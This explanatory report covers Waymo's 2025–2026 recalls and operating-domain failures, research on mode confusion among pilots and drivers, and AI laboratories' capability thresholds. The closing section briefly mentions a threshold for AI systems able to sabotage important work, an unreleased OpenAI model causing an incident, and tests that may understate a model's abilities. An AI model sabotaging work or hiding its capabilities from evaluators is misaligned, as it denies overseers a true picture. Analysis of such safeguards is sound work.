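Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) explain in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a Level 4 system can't rely on an immediate human response as its main protection. It has to reach a *minimal risk condition* without the driver. SAE J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue the trip.

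A "minimal" risk is not necessarily low. Some of the researchers behind the teleoperation paper had earlier simulated a car losing its connection to a remote driver on an urban road and braking in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They concluded that this could be unsafe, depending on how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted. Brettin and colleagues argue that a car must consider its surroundings when it stops, and that even then the remaining risk may be too high.

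Many companies also use remote staff to help a car through situations it can't handle. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car is left without help in a place its own system wasn't designed to drive. Brettin and colleagues propose that a car should go only where it could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. This makes sense because stopping safely is easier than driving normally, so a car could be allowed into some places where it needs advice to continue, as long as it could stop safely without it.

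### A boundary redrawn after a flood

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Level 4 car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. In Waymo's account, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It was swept into a creek, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

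Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, and on 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps.

Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive after the event. The cars' behaviour at the limit of those conditions was also wrong, because a car that detects possibly impassable water should stop. By keeping cars away from such roads, Waymo avoided depending on that behaviour while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in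 development.

The new boundary failed within weeks. More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Waymo told the newspaper that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that one car had to be recovered and a handful of others were delayed.

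The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip that one of the newspaper's videographers took in a Waymo that day. The car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then got stuck a third time, under a bridge, after taking the lane with more water. The trip took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

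Waymo had excluded conditions with a high risk of flooding, but it had to infer that risk partly from weather information, and the water arrived before it had done so. The cars were therefore wrongly placed in a situation that the new boundary was meant to exclude. The car park incident shows a different gap, because the recall concerned only higher-speed roads. The car's attempt to reach a safe stop also took it into the water. Waymo said that weather alerts were just one of its inputs, but did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

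Waymo could have left a wider safety margin by suspending service whenever heavy rain was forecast. This would have prevented more of these incidents but also cancelled many safe trips. During the May storms, it suspended service in several cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston.

In September, Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio again. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better and route around it. These changes go beyond the interim remedy because they should help a car that meets water nobody predicted. CultureMap does not say whether they are the final remedy NHTSA had asked for, so it's unclear whether the recall work is complete.

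### Closing, reopening and closing the freeways

Waymo had a similar problem with construction zones on freeways (US motorways), but this time the regulator eventually set the boundary. In the first incidents, in Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into pre-planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

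These incidents had different causes. An operator can find out about a planned closure and put it on a map. The Bay Area cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down if the car might be in one. It began to return to freeways on 25 June. Bay Area freeway rides were due back at the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

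On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt near the Route 101 site and no collision had occurred there.

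Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, each covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

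Closing freeways to the cars works because the operator can enforce the limit with a map, and a car that never joins a freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone. Deciding when to reopen them is harder. In June, Waymo had a plausible diagnosis and a software fix, but construction zones vary a great deal, and a few months later its cars were entering them again. An operator that adds a restriction after an incident should therefore decide at the same time what evidence would justify lifting it.

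### School buses inside the domain

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation that October, the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and drove down the other side of the bus past the stop arm.

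The car was in the kind of place Waymo had designed it for, where school buses are an ordinary part of traffic, and neither the road nor the weather caused the problem. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. As with the Transpara update in breast screening, a general change to the software worsened the outcome in some individual cases.

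A better-drawn ODD would not have corrected this, though it could have reduced the number of incidents. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It had finished installing the main fix on 17 November. A suspension would have been a reasonable precaution while the company checked that the fix worked, but a service can't operate for long in most cities if its cars don't stay stopped for school buses.

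The incidents continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

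Here the software stopped and referred a doubtful case to a person, as advocates of deferral would want, but the person got it wrong. To judge whether such referrals help, Waymo would need to know how often remote staff misjudge a school bus they see on a screen. It could also reduce the harm from a wrong answer by keeping the car stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta schools six. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

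The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the inquiry opened almost a year afterward, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become rarer. But if the fix had worked completely, there would have been hardly any later incidents. The January case also suggests that there was more than one cause, and NHTSA has said it will investigate what caused the later incidents.

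### Crash rates inside the domain

These failures should be weighed against Waymo's crash record, which looks very good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

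To make the comparison fair, the researchers used human crashes from the same areas, left out freeways, and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also allowed for injury crashes not reported to police. All of them worked for Waymo, but the study was peer-reviewed, and the differences are too large to be easily explained by the choice of benchmark. Waymo's cars were probably substantially safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operated.

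The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death, more than four times the distance in the study, to show that its rate was lower. Serious injuries are more common, but the Waymo data still included few of them, so the true reduction could be well above or below 85%.

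The operational design domain (ODD) also affects the comparison with human drivers. A fleet that suspends service in storms accumulates few miles in them, while the human figures include people who drive through them. Suspending service is a safety benefit for Waymo's passengers, but some will still need to get home and may do so in a car driven by a person.

A crash rate also misses violations that end without a collision. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to the school bus fault, and none involved a crash. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week, or roughly 14 million miles over that period, so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Even if the fault had led to a collision, one more crash among tens of millions of miles would barely have changed the average. To find the fault, somebody had to count encounters with school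 buses separately.

The record also applies only to the ODD in which Waymo compiled it. An operator can learn little from the 56.7 million miles about freeways, where speeds are higher and stopping in a lane is more dangerous, so the case for opening freeways has to be based on miles driven on them.

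## How often do people mistake which mode an automated system is in?

Dividing decisions between people and machines in advance works only if people know which division applies. Mode confusion is a mistake about which mode is active or what that mode does. For example, a well-defined operational design domain does not protect a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people mistake an automated system's mode. Airline pilots report two or three episodes a year of mode confusion or the broader class of surprises that includes it. But when researchers test pilots on particular situations, they find many more mistaken beliefs than you would expect from those reports.

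### How people lose track of the mode

People mistake modes partly because there are so many. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing researchers who estimated in 2004 that a typical airliner has about 25, covering thrust, direction and vertical movement. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude with the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route.

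The mode can also change without the pilot doing anything at that moment. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* distinguishes three kinds of change. A pilot can press a button that takes effect at once, or arm a mode that starts later, when the aircraft meets some condition, such as reaching the radio beam that leads down to the runway. The system can also switch modes without any instruction, for example to stop the aircraft from flying too fast.

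Sometimes a pilot changes the mode while trying to do something else. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner with a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines went to idle and the autopilot ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. A pilot could start it by pulling the altitude knob after choosing a lower altitude, or by pulling the speed knob while another particular mode was active. It also started if the pilot chose a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods believe that a crew approaching Bangalore triggered it in this third way without realising it. The crew discovered the mistake ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

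Feedback about the mode is often weak. In aircraft, the main sign of a change is a short code at the top of a flight display, such as "V/S" for vertical speed. On Boeing aircraft a green box appears briefly around a new code, but Boeing's research found that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of these changes. Many of these misses are probably harmless, because pilots can also tell what the system is doing from the throttles and the movement of the aircraft.

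The last factor is an incomplete *mental model*, or idea of how the system behaves. Pilots tend to rely on a few familiar modes, and they can fly for years without meeting a situation that exposes a gap in their knowledge of the others.

### The autothrottle below and above 64 knots

The Boeing 737-300's autothrottle sets engine thrust by moving the throttle levers. At the start of the take-off roll, the pilot moves the levers forward by hand and presses a button. The autothrottle then pushes the levers to take-off thrust, and the display shows "N1". If the pilot pulls the levers back at this stage and lets go, the autothrottle moves them forward again, so to abandon the take-off, the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle.

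At 64 knots the system switches modes, and the display changes to "THR HOLD". The autothrottle stops moving the levers, so if the pilot pulls them back, they stay back.

The same action therefore has different results at 60 knots and at 70, although the pilot has done nothing to change the mode. A pilot who has only pulled the levers back at higher speeds could reasonably conclude that this is always enough.

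### What 20 airline pilots knew

Sarter and Woods tested this and other situations with 20 airline pilots, who each flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300. Fourteen already flew that aircraft and had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures. The researchers designed the flight to include problems they had found by surveying pilots and watching training sessions. They also questioned the pilots during quiet periods and after the flight.

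Most of the pilots handled routine work well. Fewer than six had difficulty with tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. But on each of seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots showed deficiencies. The table gives results for five of these seven tasks.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 disconnected it without prompting |
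| Predict the mode labels during the take-off roll | 5 of 20 named both main labels |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Leave the approach mode once it is following the runway's beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Say what happens if the beam for vertical guidance fails below 1,500 feet | 15% knew |

For the aborted take-off, 16 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake by hand. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised that they had missed a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back to be safe. One of the four who gave the right answer thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented.

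Thirteen of the 16 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle controlled thrust during take-off. The other three could explain it but had not applied what they knew, which Sarter and Woods call *inert knowledge*. A pilot with inert knowledge could pass a written exam and still make the mistake on the runway.

When the observer made the vertical guidance beam fail during the approach, its symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice.

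Experience helped with some tasks. After entering a new target, such as an altitude, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to turn on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups did not differ much on the aborted take-off.

The result shows that most of a group of professional pilots can be wrong about what controls the engines without knowing it. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The 80% figure doesn't measure how often pilots are confused about the mode in general, or even in aborted take-offs. Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to cause trouble, and the pilots described the aborted take-off without carrying it out. In a real one, some would probably feel the levers moving forward and respond.

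A larger study also found big gaps in pilots' knowledge. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed answers from 178 airline pilots, who each had to explain three events in which a working system did something unexpected. For the easiest event, in which an aircraft turned sharply towards a runway's guidance beam and flew through it, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. This fell to 21% for the hardest, in which an aircraft missed its altitude restrictions during a programmed descent. Neither flying experience nor where pilots had learned about automation predicted who would do well. Some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, which could account for some of the wrong answers.

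### What pilots report from ordinary flights

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about times when the automation did something they did not expect. The pilots averaged about three of these surprises a year. Fewer than 10% put the aircraft in an undesired state, and de Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has one serious enough to report only every one to three years.

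*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) gives more detail on the same survey. The researchers recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' union, websites and preflight briefings, and asked them about the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" Only one of the surprises damaged an aircraft. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one for every 110 flights.

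In June 2021, 145 pilots answered the Brazilian study's online questionnaire, which was specifically about mode confusion and was advertised mainly through an airline staff association and messaging groups. They reported an average of about two cases in their last year of flying, and a third reported none. More experienced pilots reported fewer. Most respondents said mode confusion had little effect on the flight, and the usual consequence was a correction to the aircraft's vertical path.

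A third source is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from US crews. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 558 airline reports from 2012 that mentioned automation, and 234 of them described a surprise. In 149 of those, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. Just over half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and controllers often change their instructions.

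Trippe and Mauro classified only ten of the 234 surprises as unexpected mode changes, but mode confusion may have caused more, because they sorted the surprises by what the crew noticed. If a pilot misunderstood a mode and the aircraft then left its assigned altitude, the report would probably count as an altitude problem.

### Why these numbers don't give a true rate

Pilots can report only the mode confusion they notice. If a pilot is wrong about the mode for ten minutes and nothing unusual happens, the episode won't appear in a survey or an incident file. These missing cases could easily outnumber the reported ones, and collecting more survey responses wouldn't reveal them.

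The surveys also measure different things, so the Dutch figure of three and the Brazilian figure of two are not estimates of the same rate. A faulty sensor can cause an automation surprise even when the pilot knows which mode is active, and a pilot can be confused about the mode without being surprised. Both figures also depend on pilots' memory. One Brazilian pilot said that mode confusion was rare but reported more than 20 cases in a year. With 145 respondents, that answer alone adds about 0.14 to the average.

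Incident files also can't show how often surprises happen per flight, because nobody knows how many flights the files represent. The 234 surprises were 42% of the automation-related reports. The files also contain an unusual selection of events. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots had discovered their latest surprise themselves, and air traffic controllers had discovered none. In the US reports, controllers noticed the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20% of all cases, and in 69% of those where the aircraft went off course. Crews are probably more likely to report a mistake that a controller has already seen.

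To measure how often pilots mistake the mode, researchers would have to ask them at random moments, including when nothing seems wrong, which mode the system is in and compare their answers with the actual mode. They could do this in a simulator, but frequent questions would remind pilots to look at the display.

### An airliner in the wrong descent mode

Most mode confusion is harmless, but in 1992 an Airbus A320 descended much too fast and crashed near Strasbourg, France. According to the accident report, which Rosenkrans quotes, the crew commanded the fast descent unintentionally because they had selected one vertical autopilot mode while believing the autopilot was in another.

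Sarter and Woods describe how an airliner of that period made such a mistake easy. Pilots used the same display to set either a rate or an angle of descent, depending on the mode, and a rate of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path loses about 660 feet a minute, so using the descent-rate mode by mistake would bring it down nearly four times as fast. A pilot who double-checked only the number would miss the error. Unlike the MCAS failures, this mistake can happen without a faulty sensor.

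Pilots can also miss a mode change that the system makes. Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

### Drivers with several levels of assistance

Cars have fewer modes than airliners, but most drivers get little or no training in using them. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) studied 16 people driving an unfamiliar car on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. The car had a manual mode, a Level 2 mode that required hands on the wheel, and a hands-free Level 3 mode in which a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. All 16 had used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and the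 researchers introduced the car to them much as a dealer would.

Each person drove for about 45 minutes and used one dashboard display on the way out and another on the way back, in varying order. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), a second analysis of the same 16 drivers, explains that display A showed only the most relevant information, while display B gave more explicit prompts about what the car could do and what the driver had to do.

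| Error or behaviour | Drivers | Times with display A | Times with display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a request to take over | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Turned off Level 2 by accident | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 4 or 15 | 16 | 3 |

The last row has two figures for the number of drivers because Kim and colleagues give four in their text and 15 in their table.

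The third row is the most worrying, although it contains only three cases. When Level 3 ended, the car always went to manual driving. Two drivers had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. If they had let go of the wheel, nobody would have been steering. All three cases happened at a driver's first takeover request, so even brief practice might have prevented some of them.

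Other drivers don't know which systems their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners and lessees of recent cars for which adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were standard equipment. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% wrongly believed it had no lane keeping. This sample is much larger, but the survey measured whether people knew which systems their car had, not which mode was active. Because every car had both systems, it also could not count people who believe they have a feature that is missing, which may be the more dangerous mistake.

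Earlier studies on real roads also found confusion about the active mode. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) describe three studies of Teslas in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*. In one, drivers believed the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed or was in manual mode. They often discovered their mistake when the car behaved unexpectedly or a researcher said something, rather than by looking at the display. Without a researcher in the car, they would presumably have stayed confused for longer.

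### Does behaviour reveal what a driver believes?

Most of the Gothenburg figures count what drivers did, but Plum and Shi (2025) argue in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that such behaviour doesn't prove what drivers know. In their example, a driver using Level 2 answers a text message. The driver may be confused about the mode and think the car is in Level 3, or may know it is in Level 2 and decide to text anyway. A driver with a mistaken belief can also behave correctly, by chance or because the car's design encourages it.

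Suppose 20 of 100 drivers are wrong about the mode. Ten of them keep their hands on the wheel out of habit, and the other ten let go. Of the 80 who know the mode, eight let go anyway. A researcher who treats letting go as a sign of confusion will count 18 confused drivers, which is close to the true number, but will wrongly include eight and miss ten. If the threat of a fine then stopped the eight who knowingly let go, the count would fall to 10, and the researcher might report that mode confusion had nearly halved when it had not changed.

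The objection applies to the five drivers in Gothenburg who let go of the wheel in Level 2. In two of the 11 instances, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if to test what the car would do. Kim and colleagues accept that some drivers may have been testing the system or misunderstood the instructions. The drivers who kept hold of the wheel in Level 3 may just have been cautious, although one said they were still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

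Drivers may misunderstand a direct question about which mode the system is in, and slow reactions can come from tiredness as well as confusion. Plum and Shi recommend combining measures of what drivers do, where they look and what they say about the mode. As a simple version, an operator could ask "Who is steering now?" soon after a driver does something unexpected.

### Inattentive people or a poorly matched system?

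Researchers disagree about why people lose track of the mode. Some think people come to trust automation too much and stop checking it. Others attribute the confusion to poor coordination between people and the system, which acts on its own, gives little feedback and leaves people to interpret it with incomplete knowledge. Too much trust would be a reason for operators to make people more vigilant, while poor coordination would be more of a reason to change the system and prepare people for ambiguous situations.

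De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare a model of each kind. They reasoned that if excessive trust were the problem, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust, pilots should often learn of the surprise from an alarm or a colleague, and they should mention overtrust as a cause. Instead, 59% of pilots said their trust had not changed, and 89% had discovered the surprise themselves. The pilots named too much trust or complacency as a cause of only 38 of the 180 surprises (21%).

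This is weak evidence against the first account, because complacent pilots would miss many surprises and might not recognise or admit their complacency when they noticed one. The pilots most often gave a system malfunction as the cause (63% of cases). De Boer and Dekker interpret this as poor understanding of the system, because aircraft systems are very reliable, but the pilots themselves cited a lack of knowledge far less often. In the Brazilian survey, the top two causes were a high workload and a lack of situational awareness.

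Sarter and Woods's results are better evidence for the coordination account. Sixteen of 20 pilots left out the same step, probably because they had learned the same incomplete procedure from similar training and experience. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless people would tend to make different mistakes.

The US incident reports show why both accounts can seem right. Trippe and Mauro could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases, and 66% of these involved a human error in operating the automation. But in 72% of those errors, the pilot was responding to something else, usually an instruction from air traffic control. An investigator who looks only at the error will blame the pilot, but one who looks at what preceded it may find a late change of route that left the pilot little time to reprogram the computer. Trippe and Mauro therefore recommend changing arrival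 and approach procedures as well as training and displays.

### What reduces mode confusion

The evidence that better displays reduce mode confusion is mixed. In Gothenburg, drivers tried to start Level 3 in the wrong place 16 times with display A and three times with the more explicit display B. But they took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 more often with display B, and all three cases of confusion after a takeover request happened with it. The numbers are small and some drivers repeated the same error, so these differences are weak evidence about the displays. Novakazi and colleagues attribute much of the misuse to drivers' existing beliefs about automated cars, which a display may not correct.

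Aviation regulators have also tried to improve displays and controls. Under US rules that took effect in 2006, manufacturers should consider past sources of confusion, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike. The accompanying guidance suggests boxing or flashing a newly active mode on the display for about ten seconds. Since pilots missed many of Boeing's green boxes, highlighting a code alone is probably not enough. Trippe and Mauro propose displays that show where the automation will take the aircraft, so pilots could spot a mistake before the aircraft goes off course.

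Having fewer modes addresses the problem more directly. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design with only seven modes and labels, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", that describe what the aircraft is doing. It was a proposal for future aircraft, so there were no results from airline service, but there is some experimental support from cars. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2.

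Removing a mode presumably means losing something useful. Mohammad and colleagues consider strict limits impractical across the car industry because regulations and manufacturers' strategies vary so much. A company that runs its own fleet could more easily disable a level of assistance that its drivers rarely need.

Training helps, but pilots already receive far more of it than drivers and still have large gaps in their understanding. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors. Sarter and Woods recommend that pilots practise rare situations and transitions between modes, because knowing the facts was not always enough in their study. For example, an airline could have every 737 pilot abort a simulated take-off at 40 knots and feel the throttles move forward again. This would fix that particular gap, but it wouldn't help the airline find gaps it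 doesn't know about.

*Formal checking* can find some of those before anyone flies the aircraft. Engineers write the rules for changing modes as a mathematical model, state a property that should always hold, and use software to search every combination of modes and inputs for an exception. Suppose the property is that the throttles stay back whenever the pilot pulls them back. For the 737-300, the software would find an exception when the autothrottle is on and the speed is below 64 knots. The engineers could then change the rule, add a warning or teach pilots about the exception.

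Rosenkrans describes how a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied this method to a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. Although the analysis was partial, it found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and unexpected ways of entering and leaving unusual modes. The method works only for properties that someone has thought to state, and it can't predict which exceptions will confuse people. To learn that, a manufacturer would still need to ask ordinary pilots in a simulator what they expect to happen.

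## Do AI laboratories' deployment tiers stay valid after release?

AI laboratories apply a capability threshold by testing a model for the dangerous ability before release, comparing the results with the threshold and adding the matching safeguards.

Suppose a company worries that a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon. Its testers might measure how well the model answers difficult laboratory questions and how much further novices get with its help. If the help looks substantial, the company adds filters that block dangerous requests and tightens security against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

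This takes more judgement than comparing a scan's score with a cut-off of 7. The threshold describes harm that someone could do in the world, but the tests measure something easier and safer, so people have to decide whether the test results imply that the harm is possible. Recent experience suggests that such a judgement does not stay valid for long, and that release is too late to make it. In 2026 Anthropic redefined two of its thresholds, and an OpenAI model caused a serious incident before the company had released it.

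### Who decides on a tier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage important work, and the fourth covers automating research, especially AI research.

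The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals would create anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of certain kinds.

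OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them while it develops a Critical one. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Google DeepMind uses *critical capability levels* in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025. It runs tests that should warn it before a model reaches one of these levels, and internal safety councils review its response.

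| Company | What triggers a tier | Who decides | When the company looks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A judgement that a model has crossed one of four thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Every three to six months, and sooner for much more capable models |
| OpenAI | A model reaching High or Critical | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group | Continuing reassessment of safeguards |
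| Google DeepMind | An early-warning result close to a critical level | Internal safety councils | Repeated tests as models improve |

OpenAI has a separate document for meeting legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under it, the company reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months to comply with European Union rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

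Anthropic used to attach a list of required controls to each level. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control. It also separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and at the threshold for new biological weapons it commits to less than it recommends. It recommends that the industry have safeguards that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get past, while it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses.

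### A threshold that is hard to define

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

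Doubling here means making two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double speed, they would make an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

The July revision addressed a case the earlier wording had left unclear, in which AI tools greatly speed up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it by the same amount. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the existing trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable, but it means a model could transform how research is done and still stay below the threshold.

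The wording matters because Anthropic may be close to the threshold. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, probably in part because of AI used in research. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. Whether it has met the definition could depend on how much weight its staff give to well-specified tasks. An outsider can read Anthropic's reasons for each revision in the policy's change log but can't easily tell whether a new definition corrects a mistake or avoids an inconvenient result.

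### Why a test before release can mislead

Tests may understate what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions, more attempts or a little extra training. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to allow for this with fixed numbers, including a sixfold safety margin between current models and the threshold. It dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large the margin should be.

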